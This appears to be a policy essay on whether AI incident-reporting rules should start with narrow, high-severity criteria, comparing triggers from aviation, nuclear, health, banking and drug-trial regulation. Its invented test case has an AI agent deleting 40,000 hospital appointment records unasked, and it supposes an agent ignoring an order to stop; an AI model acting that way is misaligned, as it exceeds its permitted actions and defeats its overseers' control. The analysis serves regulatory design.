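# Narrow versus Broad Incident-Reporting Criteria: Should a New Regime Start with High-Severity Events?

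## What reporting criteria are, and the argument for starting narrow

An incident-reporting system collects accounts of things that went wrong, or nearly did, for a body that can act on them. In the United States, airlines report certain accidents and collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), hospitals report severe incidents to state agencies, and makers of medical devices report malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency can then look for causes and warn others who face the same risk. In some systems it can also investigate the organisation at fault and fine it.

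A reporting trigger is a rule that determines whether an organisation must report an event, and a reporting system's triggers together make up its reporting criteria. Narrow criteria cover few events, usually because they require severe harm. Broad criteria may also cover minor harms, events that caused no harm, and dangerous conditions that have not yet led to an event.

Governments are now choosing such criteria for artificial intelligence. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, which includes chatbots, as of July 2025. California followed later that year with SB 53. People who draft these rules are often advised to start with a short list of severe events and lengthen it as they gain experience.

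### Learning and accountability

Incident reports can help an industry learn from its failures and help a regulator hold someone responsible for them. *To Err Is Human* (2000), the Institute of Medicine's study of medical error in the United States, matched each purpose to a different kind of reporting system. Under mandatory systems, which serve accountability, the law requires hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, usually to a state regulator with the power to investigate and penalise. Voluntary systems serve learning and focus on errors that did little or no harm. Staff usually report these errors in confidence, and nobody is fined. The study recommended having both systems, managed separately.

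The separation is practical, because a nurse who expects a penalty will not volunteer her own mistake. Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, found that systems with both goals are rare because the goals tend to require opposite designs. Their main example of a successful voluntary system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it for the FAA, and pilots have less to fear from NASA because it does not regulate airlines. The FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions. But even excellent rules about what to report do not guarantee that a voluntary system will receive many reports. When the Federal Railroad Administration copied the model, again with NASA as the operator, only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined.

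### Incident, near miss, hazard, serious harm

Suppose the carpet on an office staircase has come loose. The loose carpet is a hazard, a condition that could lead to an incident. If an employee trips on it but catches the handrail, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. An incident is any event that caused or could have caused harm, so the term includes both the near miss and a fall in which someone sprains a wrist. If the fall breaks someone's hip, the harm is serious.

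Not all official definitions divide the staircase example this way. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm and classes near misses as hazards. The glossary in the World Health Organization's (WHO) *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) counts hazards as a kind of incident. A legal requirement to "report all incidents" would therefore cover only the sprained wrist under the OECD's definition, the wrist and the stumble under Wei and Heim's, and the wrist, the stumble and the loose carpet under the WHO's.

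The meaning of "serious" is just as flexible. Perset and Aranda define a serious AI incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Because most of these criteria themselves use the word "serious," they add that seriousness depends heavily on context and that each jurisdiction may define it differently. They also allow for small incidents that add up to a serious one, which a rule applied to each event separately would miss.

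The severity threshold greatly affects how many reports a regime receives. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. If that hospital had asked staff to report only major harm, it would have received fewer than ten reports for every thousand it actually received.

### The California recommendation

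*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) states the case for starting narrow most clearly. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the study in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. The report's fourth section proposes government-run "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine, for AI systems in use.

They recommend starting with narrow criteria based on "a tightly defined set of harms", because they think this makes reports consistent and comprehensive. The agency in charge should then review submissions frequently, look for new sources of risk, and decide whether to revise the criteria. They suggest that legislators could authorize the agency to expand the scope itself. They also want a voluntary channel for users alongside mandatory reporting by developers, because the two together yield more evidence than either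 would alone. They do not say whether users' reports would have to meet the same narrow criteria.

This recommendation combines two separate properties, tightness and narrowness. Criteria are tight if everyone reads them the same way, and they can be tight without being narrow. "Report every collision between an aircraft and an animal" is a broad rule that leaves little room for disagreement, and one study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA. Criteria can also be narrow and loose. American rules on vehicle safety defects concern a serious matter, but when it was unclear which documents carmakers had to hand over, some denied that the problems were safety-related, in one case before recalling vehicles for the same problems. Consistency comes mostly from tightness, so the case for narrowness has to rest on other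 grounds.

The same section of the California study also argues for breadth. Because nobody knows all the risks of frontier models, Bommasani and colleagues write, the criteria should be "broad enough to encompass unforeseen or emergent sources of risk", though tailored enough not to complicate the assessment of risk. One way to reconcile the two passages is to define the harm strictly but leave the cause open. A rule such as "report any death to which a model contributed" covers a single harm, however it comes about. Bommasani and colleagues seem to have something like this in mind when they suggest defining incidents by material harm to life, physical property or financial interests, so that regulators need not list every danger in advance. But such a rule only covers dangers that have already caused harm, so it would miss a model that behaves in an alarming new way and does no damage.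 The study also never specifies the tightly defined set of harms, and several people who commented on the draft complained that it lacked precise definitions of "incident" and "harm".

### How much evidence stands behind it

Bommasani and colleagues offer very little evidence that overly broad criteria are a danger. They write that past efforts in other fields have "sometimes suffered from overly inclusive reporting criteria", which risk "drowning signal in noise", but they name no such effort and cite no source for this. Their most relevant citation, attached to their remark about tailored criteria, is a comment from eight trade associations to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

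A letter from the same eight associations, in the Bank Policy Institute's *Banks, Telecom and Electric Sectors Call for Changes to CIRCIA* (2024), makes this argument. CIRCIA is a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and CISA had proposed detailed rules for it. The associations, which represent banks, telecoms firms and electricity companies, told CISA that it "significantly underestimates the volume of reports it would receive". They urged it to cover only "truly impactful incidents" and to let operators determine which incidents had affected their operations. The letter gives no estimate of the volume, and its claim is a forecast about a rule not yet in force, made on behalf of firms that would have to comply with it. The associations may well have been right, and their members know their own incident logs better than anyone, but the letter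 does not document a reporting system that broad criteria ruined.

In medicine, the Institute of Medicine committee concluded in 2000 that mandatory reporting should be "narrowly defined", because reports cost money to write and process and do no good unless someone follows them up. Its staff had interviewed officials in 13 states with reporting programmes. New York was receiving about 20,000 reports a year, while Colorado had received 17 in its first two years. Few states combined their reports to look for trends, which the officials blamed on a shortage of resources and on hospitals' poor, uneven reports. Twenty years later, Liam Donaldson's foreword to the World Health Organization guidance listed high volume and insufficient resources among the main reasons health systems seldom investigate incidents in depth.

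This is better evidence that agencies get overwhelmed by reports than that broad criteria are the cause. The state programmes struggled even though they mostly covered injuries to patients and problems with buildings, which is far from an all-inclusive list. Colorado's problem was that it received too few reports.

### A narrower version, and the opposite view

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, has argued for a narrower focus than California's. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), he warned that sweeping requirements would burden both developers and the businesses that deploy AI. He said well-intentioned disclosure mandates sometimes "backfire" and produce information of little use. He preferred "a more focused approach on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities".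 That would restrict reporting by both severity and what the AI system can do, and his published remarks include no plan to widen the criteria later. He also thought that reporting could expose companies to lawsuits, and that this risk would hurt any such proposal's chances of adoption.

Thierer was responding to a proposal for a national AI incident database from the Future Society, a nonprofit. The two sides disagree less than the format of a news story suggests. Caroline Jeanmarie, who directs the group's work on US AI governance, would make reporting mandatory only for high-consequence events such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Companies would report near misses and operational failures voluntarily. She disagreed with Thierer about lawsuits, arguing that a company that shares incidents and acts on what it learns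 has documents to prove that it behaved reasonably.

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, another policy organisation, proposes starting broad instead. It recommends a voluntary national hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that would collect "a broad swath" of events from the first day. The hub would accept anything that fits the OECD's definitions of incident and hazard, including near misses and dangerous capabilities that have not yet hurt anyone. Companies, researchers and members of the public could report.

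Croxton and colleagues would reverse the California sequence by collecting a wide range of reports first and having NIST work out the categories from them. They favor this order because existing databases rely mainly on press coverage and probably capture a small fraction of incidents, and because experts have not agreed on what an AI incident is. To keep the burden down without a short list of reportable events, they would ask for plenty of detail but require almost none, let reporters conceal their identity from everyone but the hub's staff, and possibly give contributors earlier or fuller access to the data. NIST does not enforce rules, which should make reporters more willing to trust it.

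They estimate the cost at $10–25 million a year, based on the budgets of other federal programmes. The estimate doesn't cover how many reports would arrive or how many people would be needed to read them, which a defender of narrow criteria would want to know first. The hub could just as easily receive too few reports as too many. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model will carry over to AI, since developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

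A government could adopt both designs, with a narrow reporting duty for developers and a broad hub for voluntary reports. The remaining disagreement is about what the law should require at the start.

### Four claims

The advice to start narrow combines at least four claims, and any one of them could be true even if the others are false.

1. Broad criteria lower the quality of reports. Quality has two sides here: precision, the share of submitted reports that concern events the agency needs to know about, and coverage, the share of those events that firms do report. It is easy to see how narrow criteria could raise precision. The promise of "comprehensive" reports is a claim about coverage, and that is harder to credit, since an event outside the criteria may never reach the agency.

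2. Broad criteria overload the agency. This depends on staff and tools as much as on the number of reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate in the billions of dollars for CISA to handle mandatory cyber reports over ten years, and still expect the benefits to be far larger.

3. Severe events are the right ones to begin with. An agency could keep its list short in other ways, for example by asking for every near miss of one particular kind. The Institute of Medicine committee favoured serious events partly because they are "easy to identify and hard to conceal". That makes the duty easy to enforce. It also means that the agency might have heard about many of them anyway.

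4. Narrow regimes do widen later. California's breach-notification law, which legislators have amended several times to cover more kinds of information, is the one example that Bommasani and colleagues give. Much hangs on this claim, because a legislature that accepts blind spots for the first few years is counting on someone to remove them. If nobody does, the starter list becomes the permanent one.

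## The parts of a reporting trigger

Whoever drafts a short list of severe events has to make at least eight choices, including the type of event, whether potential harm counts, and the level of severity. The drafter can be strict about one and lax about another, so the advice to "start narrow" is incomplete unless it is clear which choices should be narrow.

The following invented case will serve as a test throughout. A hospital uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to tidy its booking system. A software vendor built the agent on a large developer's model. At 11 p.m. on a Friday, the agent deletes 40,000 appointment records. Staff notice on Saturday morning and restore the records by 5 a.m. on Sunday, 30 hours after the deletion. Nobody gets hurt. On Monday, an engineer reads the logs and finds that the agent deleted the records.

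### Eight settings

The first part of a trigger is the type of event. Wei and Heim divide incidents into safety, rights and security incidents, and a law may cover only one of these. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, instead proposes that a developer write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced system. This is a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable risk of, say, helping someone mount a cyberattack. After release, the developer would have to report any event that weakens a claim in that argument. The scope of the duty then depends on what the developer chose to claim. If the case contained no claim about agents and databases, the developer would probably not have to report the hospital's loss.

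Next, the drafter must decide whether potential harm counts. Wei and Heim add a fourth stage, the "situation", to the sequence of hazard, near miss and harm. A situation arises when a hazard meets the outside world. At the hospital, the agent's ability to delete records without asking anyone is a hazard, and connecting it to the live booking system creates a situation. If a clerk had reversed the deletion within a minute, that would have been a near miss. The 30-hour loss is a near miss if only injuries count as harm, but a harm event if a lost service counts too.

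Severity also needs to be defined. *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (eCFR, 1988), a set of US aviation rules, treats an injury as serious if it requires more than 48 hours in hospital, starting within seven days of the injury. A broken bone also qualifies, unless it is a simple fracture of a finger, toe or nose. Airlines are much less likely to disagree about how long a passenger stayed in hospital than about whether she was badly hurt. Potential severity is harder to judge. Whether the loss of 40,000 appointments could have killed someone depends on how many were urgent and how quickly the staff could have reconstructed them.

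The same aviation rules require only a loose link between the aircraft and the harm. An accident must be "associated with the operation of an aircraft" and happen between the time anyone boards to fly and the time everyone has got off. Nobody has to show that the aircraft caused the injury. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. The first is a stricter test, based on whether AI was a causal factor and with what confidence. Suppose a hospital clerk had clicked "approve" on a long list of deletions that the agent proposed. A loose link would cover the event without the argument a strict test would start about whether the clerk or the agent caused it.

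A trigger also has to specify who must report. In aviation it is the operator, meaning whoever causes or authorises the flight. In the hospital case it could be the hospital, the vendor or the developer. The hospital knows about the appointments within hours, but the developer may never hear of them. A duty that binds only developers therefore captures fewer events than its list suggests. Aviation partly avoids this problem by inviting reports from many groups. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes, for groups ranging from dispatchers to flight attendants.

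A drafter can also limit which systems count, and at what stage of their use. Ortega's proposal covers only the most capable systems, and only after public release, though Ortega notes that developers could write the same kind of safety argument for systems they use internally. If the hospital's agent ran on an older, cheaper model, it would be exempt regardless of what it deleted. Tests are another case to consider, because testers provoke failures on purpose and nobody wants a report of each one. Under the eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, an American plant need not report a safety system that activates as part of a pre-planned test, but the exemption does not apply if the system activates during the test in a way that nobody planned.

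A reporting trigger may or may not count small incidents together. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, does so in some cases. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), the incidents must occur at least twice within six months, share an apparent root cause, and together meet the test for a major incident. Most firms must check for such patterns every month. If the agent had deleted 500 appointments at each of 80 clinics, the total would still be 40,000, but no clinic would see more than 500. Counting the incidents together would then help only if the vendor or the developer had to add them up.

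The last setting is what the reporter must know before the clock starts. American nuclear plants must report most events within one, four or eight hours of the occurrence. The European Union's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity (2022) gives organisations 24 hours from when they become aware of a significant incident. The International Health Regulations, under which countries report disease outbreaks and other health threats to the WHO, also allow 24 hours, but from when a country has *assessed* the event. A slow assessment therefore delays the deadline, although the regulations also expect countries to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), changes "may" to "should" in the provision on keeping the WHO advised while a country lacks the information to decide. For the hospital, the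 clock starts on Friday night if it runs from the occurrence, on Saturday morning if it runs from awareness, and on Monday if the reporter must know that an AI system was responsible.

These restrictions compound. If each of the eight settings removed half of the events that the others let through, only one event in 256 would remain. Real settings overlap, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a law can become extremely narrow without any one clause looking restrictive. Compounding also lets a drafter keep one setting, such as potential harm, broad and use the others to limit the number of reports.

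### A list of named events

American aviation does this. Under 49 CFR 830.5, an aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, of every accident and of twelve kinds of serious incident. These include a fire in flight, a mid-air collision, the loss of more than half of the cockpit displays, and an airliner's landing on a taxiway. Most items on the list require no injury, so a taxiway landing is reportable even if the airliner rolls safely to a stop.

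Two pilots would usually agree on whether a listed event happened, because most items describe something they could see or measure. Items this clear take careful drafting. For example, the item on cockpit displays excludes flickering, and the item on lost propeller blades excludes those that came off solely because they hit the ground. A few items require more judgment. An alert from the collision-avoidance system counts only if obeying it was "necessary to avert a substantial risk of collision", and two crews could disagree about whether it was.

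The notice also takes little work. An operator must file a written report within ten days of an accident, but for the listed incidents only if the NTSB requests one.

A list leaves out whatever its drafters did not think of. The regulations define an incident as any occurrence, other than an accident, that affects or could affect safe operation, but only the twelve listed kinds require immediate notice. A similar list for AI might include "an agent deletes live records without authorisation". The hospital case would then be reportable, and so would the deletion of 40 appointments unless the drafters added a minimum. If the drafters were thinking mainly about weapons and stolen models, the list would not cover the hospital case and nobody would have to report it.

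### Automatic notification of named conditions

The much shorter list in Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations names four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). According to the WHO's *IHR Brief 2*, a country must report even a single case of any of these "irrespective of the context in which it occurs", so it does not need to show that the disease is spreading.

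Unlike the aviation list, this one is not exhaustive. Countries must also assess other events of potential international concern with a flow chart, the WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*. An event is notifiable if it meets at least two of four criteria: its public health impact is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, or it carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. Otherwise, the country does not notify for now and must reassess when it learns more.

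An automatic list catches a known catastrophe at its first sign, when the number of victims is still tiny. The flow chart matters because the list misses dangers that nobody has named yet. The 2024 amendments specifically require the four questions to be applied to clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause.

National offices sometimes disagree even about the named diseases, where agreement ought to be nearly perfect once a laboratory has confirmed the case. In a survey reported in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues sent ten fictitious events to the national offices responsible for these notifications, and offices in 142 countries replied. At least 9% of the offices did not mark a case of wild polio as notifiable. The survey required them to answer the four questions even for polio, which may have misled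 some, but the result suggests that officials need training to apply even an automatic rule.

For AI, Gomez and colleagues propose three conditions of this kind: assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model); and loss of control by the developer. None requires anyone to confirm harm first. The hospital's agent doesn't clearly meet any of them, though it might meet the third if it had ignored an order to stop. A version with a flow chart could still cover the incident, because two of the answers would be yes. Losing every appointment on a Friday night is unusual, and the risk of spread is real if 200 other hospitals run the same agent.

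### Activation of a safety system

Nuclear reactors have equipment that shuts them down or cools them when something goes wrong. Under 10 CFR 50.72, American plants must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when that equipment switches on. A plant has four hours to report that its reactor protection system activated while the reactor was sustaining a chain reaction. It has eight hours to report the activation of other systems, including emergency power and the sprays that cool the containment building. The duty applies even if no radiation escaped and nobody was in danger, because the plant relied on one of its last defences.

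A rule that covered only activations would miss the worst case, in which the safety system should have worked but did not. The NRC's rule therefore covers any event that "results or should have resulted" in emergency cooling water entering the reactor system. It also covers any condition that could have prevented the plant from shutting down the reactor, removing its heat, containing radioactive material or limiting an accident. The failure of a single component is exempt if a working duplicate could have done the job.

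Instruments record when a safety system activates, so two plant operators should rarely disagree about whether it did. They have more to interpret when the rule depends on whether the signal was "valid" or whether a safety barrier was "seriously degraded". A trigger based on activation also misses damage that builds up without setting off any safeguard.

The main difficulty for AI is that developers have no standard set of safeguards. The NRC can list systems by reactor type, and even mentions the hydroelectric plant that replaces diesel generators at the Oconee station in South Carolina. An AI regulator would first have to decide which safeguards count. Suppose it chose monitors that halt an agent when it starts deleting records in bulk. If the vendor had installed one and it stopped the agent after ten deletions, the vendor would have to report an event that did the hospital almost no harm.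 If the monitor failed and the agent deleted all 40,000 records, a "should have resulted" clause would also require a report. But a vendor that never installed a monitor would have nothing to report, even though it had been the least careful. This kind of trigger works best where another rule already requires the safeguard.

### Several numeric thresholds

DORA combines numbers from several directions. A financial firm must report an incident that affects a critical service and crosses at least two of six thresholds:

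- Clients and transactions: more than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 of them, with similar limits for transactions and business partners.
- Reputation: media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, or a likely material loss of business, among other signs.
- Duration: more than 24 hours in all, or more than two hours of downtime for services that support critical functions.
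- Geography: an impact in two or more EU member states.
- Data: a loss of availability, accuracy or confidentiality that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements.
- Cost: more than €100,000, including likely costs.

This catches events that are moderately bad in several ways, even if no single effect would seem severe on its own. It misses alarming events that have little measurable effect. If an agent moved a client's money without permission and staff reversed the transfer ten minutes later, the incident might cross none of the thresholds. The European Commission saw the same weakness with cyberattacks, since an intruder may do no measurable damage at first. It therefore made a malicious break-in to a critical system reportable without a second threshold if the break-in may lead to data loss.

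Two firms with the same figures should usually reach the same answer, but they may not have the figures in time, so the regulation requires them to estimate. Some tests are not strictly numeric. Each firm must judge whether the affected function is critical, and the reputation test can depend on whether a journalist noticed the incident.

The hospital incident would qualify if the booking system counts as critical. It lasted 30 hours, six more than the limit, and the missing data disrupted the hospital's work. It is less certain whether the incident crossed the client threshold. If the 40,000 appointments belonged to 30,000 patients, that would be 12% of a hospital's patients if it had 250,000 on its books, but less than 9% if it had 350,000. The percentage makes no difference here because the incident crossed two other thresholds. If staff had restored the records in 90 minutes, the incident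 would not have crossed the duration threshold, and whether it qualified might have depended on the size of the hospital's patient list.

### A judgment word

The European Union's NIS2 directive defines an incident as "significant" if it has caused, or is capable of causing, "severe operational disruption" or financial loss to the organisation, or "considerable" damage to other people. This kind of trigger can cover almost any incident, including kinds of failure that nobody foresaw, because it does not depend on a list or a particular measurement, but it can also miss almost any incident if the person applying it interprets "severe" strictly. Organisations may report near misses voluntarily, and authorities may prioritise compulsory reports.

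The best evidence on how people apply such words comes from the four questions in the health regulations. In the survey by Haustein and colleagues, 76% to 91% of the national offices considered each of six events notifiable, but the majority on each of the other four was only 54% to 60%. One of those four was a moderate rise in dengue fever, which some offices considered serious and others did not. Haustein and colleagues concluded that only a numerical threshold could bring complete agreement on that point. In the survey, 64% of the offices also broke the two-yes rule at least once.

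*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the same questions on 175 past events. One investigator answered them using only what people knew at the time, and three experts then judged each event with hindsight. The questions flagged 44 of the 46 events that the experts judged to be of international concern, along with 80 others, so coverage was 96% and precision about 35%. Precision might be higher in practice, since officials would discard obviously minor events before asking the questions. The answers about seriousness matched the experts' view only half the time, compared with 96% for travel and trade restrictions, which are easier to define.

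These studies concern epidemics, and neither shows what officials do when a real notification would embarrass their government. Talwar and Kirk (2026), in *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023*, note that it is still unclear how national offices decide what to pass on to the WHO. A company judging whether its own product's failure was "significant" has at least as strong a reason as a government to decide that it was not.

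The hospital would probably have to report its 30 hours without appointments, though its managers could argue that the disruption was not severe because few clinics run at weekends. The phrase "capable of causing" weakens that argument, since the same deletion on a Monday would have caused more disruption.

A regulator can later add numerical thresholds to a term that requires judgment. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) did this for cloud services, data centres, online marketplaces and several other digital businesses. Under one of its tests, described in the European Commission's *Significant incidents* (2024), an incident is significant if it could cause a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. The regulation does not cover hospitals, so if a cloud company hosted the booking system, it could check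 the deletion against a figure in euros, but the hospital would still have to decide what "severe" means.

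## How broad criteria lower the quality of reports

Most events in any industry are minor, so a rule that lets in even a modest share of them can leave the serious ones badly outnumbered. A short formula shows by how much. Let b be the share of all events that are serious, meaning that the agency needs to know about them. Let s be the share of serious events that firms report, and f the share of all other events that they report. Then:

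precision = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

Suppose an industry has 10,000 events in a year, 100 of them serious. Under narrow criteria, firms report 80 of the serious events and 99 of the others. Under broad criteria, they report 95 of the serious events and 4,950 of the others.

| Trigger | Serious events reported | Other events reported | Total reports | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
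| Narrow | 80 | 99 | 179 | 45% | 80% |
| Broad | 95 | 4,950 | 5,045 | 1.9% | 95% |

The broad trigger captures 15 more serious events but also brings in 4,851 more minor reports, about 323 for each additional serious event. That may be a good tradeoff if the 15 include the first sign of a new danger, but a very bad one if the agency has only three employees to review the reports.

Most of the fall in precision comes from f, the share of minor events that firms report. If coverage stayed at 95% but firms reported only 5% of minor events, the agency would receive 590 reports and precision would be 16%. The rarity of serious events also lowers precision. If 1,000 of the 10,000 events were serious, the original broad trigger would have a precision of 17%.

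A trigger can look more precise in a trial run than it would be in use when serious events are more common in the trial. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues tested the four questions in the International Health Regulations on 175 past events, of which roughly a quarter were serious. About 35% of the events the questions flagged were serious. If the questions flagged the same shares of serious and minor events in a stream where only 1% were serious, that figure would fall to about 1.5%.

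Low precision alone doesn't destroy information. If the broad trigger covers everything the narrow one did, the agency can sort the 5,045 reports by severity and start at the top. A box on the form for deaths and injuries would let it do much of that sorting. Low precision becomes a problem when a report doesn't show how serious the event was, or when firms change what they send because they fear a penalty.

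### Why a bank might report everything

Since 1996, American banks have had to file a suspicious activity report whenever they consider a customer's activity suspicious. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that forwards them to investigators. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006; journal version 2011), the economist Előd Takáts modelled the incentives this requirement creates.

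His model has two players, a bank and a government, and a single money transfer that may or may not be laundering. They act in this order:

1. The bank decides whether to pay to examine the transfer. If it does, it sees either a high or a low warning sign, which is usually right but not always.
2. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. It can't report a transfer that it has not examined.
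3. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

In a hypothetical example, examining a transfer costs the bank $10 and filing a report costs $50. Laundering accounts for 2% of transfers, and the warning sign is right 90% of the time. A transfer with a high sign therefore has a 15.5% chance of being laundering. One with a low sign has a 0.23% chance, so the bank can never be sure that a customer is innocent.

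Suppose the government learns the truth about 1% of unreported transfers. For a transfer with a low sign, the bank's expected fine for not reporting is 0.23% × 1% × the fine. If the fine is $1 million, that comes to about $23, which is less than the $50 cost of a report, so the bank doesn't report the transfer. If the fine is $3 million, it comes to about $68, and the bank reports. Above about $2.2 million, the bank reports every transfer it examines, including the ones it thinks are innocent. If the fine is under about $88,000, the bank saves money by not examining transfers at all.

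Between those two limits, the bank reports only transfers with a high sign, which are about 69 times as likely to be laundering as the rest. In Takáts's model, the government does best when its effort on each transfer is proportional to that likelihood. It therefore uncovers the truth about 69% of reported transfers and 1% of the others, and catches about 62% of all laundering. Once the fine passes $2.2 million, the bank reports every transfer, and the government can no longer tell which ones the bank found suspicious. The government then does best by spreading its effort evenly, and catches about 9% of all laundering.

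It would also have caught 9% if the bank had never examined or reported anything, so the higher fine has eliminated all the benefit of reporting, while the bank still pays for the examinations and paperwork. Takáts calls this rise and fall in prosecutions the "Information Laffer curve", after the curve in economics that shows revenue eventually falling as a tax rate rises.

He suggests that the government could lower the fine, or promise banks with a good reporting record that it will not fine them for a certain period. He also suggests charging a fee for each report, because every additional report makes the others less useful. In the invented example, a fee of $150 would raise the switching point from $2.2 million to $8.8 million. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, since the fee works by discouraging marginal reports and doesn't need to raise revenue.

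A less obvious result is that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. When the harm is greater, the government investigates harder and is more likely to find an unreported case, so the same fine puts more pressure on the bank to report. For this reason, Takáts thought the higher fines under the USA Patriot Act of 2001 were an understandable mistake.

### How far the model carries over

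This model does not depend on broad criteria, because the bank's instructions stay the same and only the fine changes. A narrow regime could collapse in the same way if its boundary were uncertain and the penalty for not reporting were high enough.

The model does depend on the government learning only whether the bank filed a report, not how suspicious the bank was. An incident report can include much more information, such as what failed and who was affected. If firms graded their reports honestly, the agency could ignore the low grades and lose nothing. But a frightened firm might give every report the top grade, which would make the grades useless too.

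A bigger difference is whom the report is about. A bank reports its customers, and Takáts treats it as an honest informant with nothing to hide, whereas a developer that reports an AI incident is reporting itself. The developer's cost of filing therefore includes bad publicity, lawsuits and possibly an investigation, and could easily exceed $50. In the model, a higher filing cost makes excess reporting less likely and silence more likely. Charging the developer a fee for each report would make little sense, because it already has plenty of reasons not to file.

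### What happened at the banks

Takáts checked his prediction against American data from 1996 to 2004. FinCEN's penalties for failing to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' annual filings grew by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Federal money-laundering prosecutions fell after peaking in 1999, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly constant. Banks also reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, by mistake.

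In 2005 FinCEN, the agency that received the reports, complained of "defensive filing". It worried that banks thought the way to avoid trouble was to "file more reports, regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". This complaint closely fits the model.

The prosecution figures are weaker evidence. They count only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they leave out a drug dealer who was caught through a bank report but convicted mainly of dealing. Many things besides fines changed in those years, above all after the attacks of September 2001, and national trends over eight years can't separate the effect of fines from the effects of those other changes.

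*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used better data from Italy, which included records of on-site inspections and the number and quality of each bank's reports. It compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks, which filters out trends that affected every bank. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention. Contrary to what the crying-wolf theory would suggest, the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

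dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, came to a gloomier conclusion about the same country. They studied 2009 to 2012, just after Italy had told banks to use more of their own judgement about risk. They concluded that false alarms had probably increased and that the number of missed cases had fallen. However, they inferred the fall in missed cases from a theoretical model, since nobody can count laundering that went unnoticed. They also cite earlier work which found that over-reporting fell in the Netherlands and rose in the United States after similar reforms.

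Gara and colleagues' result carries more weight here because they could see which banks came under pressure and what happened to the quality of their reports. It is compatible with Takáts's curve, on which more pressure makes reports more useful up to a point and less useful after that. The Italian banks may have been on the rising part. A regulator therefore can't assume that slightly more enforcement will make reports less useful. The effect depends on where the industry already is on the curve, and a new regime has no data to determine that.

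### Safety reports from drug trials

Drug trials are a better comparison for AI in one respect, because companies report problems with their own products. In *NEW Draft Guidance*, a presentation for the FDA, Gouge explains when a sponsor, the company or institution running a trial of an unapproved drug in the United States, should send an expedited report on an individual event. It should do so only if the event meets three criteria. The event must be serious. It must be unexpected, meaning that the document describing the drug's known risks doesn't list it. And there must be evidence suggesting that the drug caused it.

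The FDA tightened the causal test in 2010. It had considered a much looser wording that would have required sponsors to report an event if a link to the drug "cannot be ruled out", which is hard to do for almost any illness. The new rule required sponsors to leave out events that were symptoms of the patient's disease or common among similar patients. This is what critics of broad criteria recommend, and it should have greatly reduced the number of useless reports.

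*The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (Jarow, Casak and colleagues, 2016) examined reports sent to the FDA office that handles drugs for cancer and blood disorders. The office received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year from 2006 to 2014, and the number per drug programme rose slightly after the new rule. Of 160 reports drawn at random from those submitted in 2015, the paper judged only 22, or 14%, to be informative. Given the sample size, the true figure could plausibly be between about 9% and 20%.

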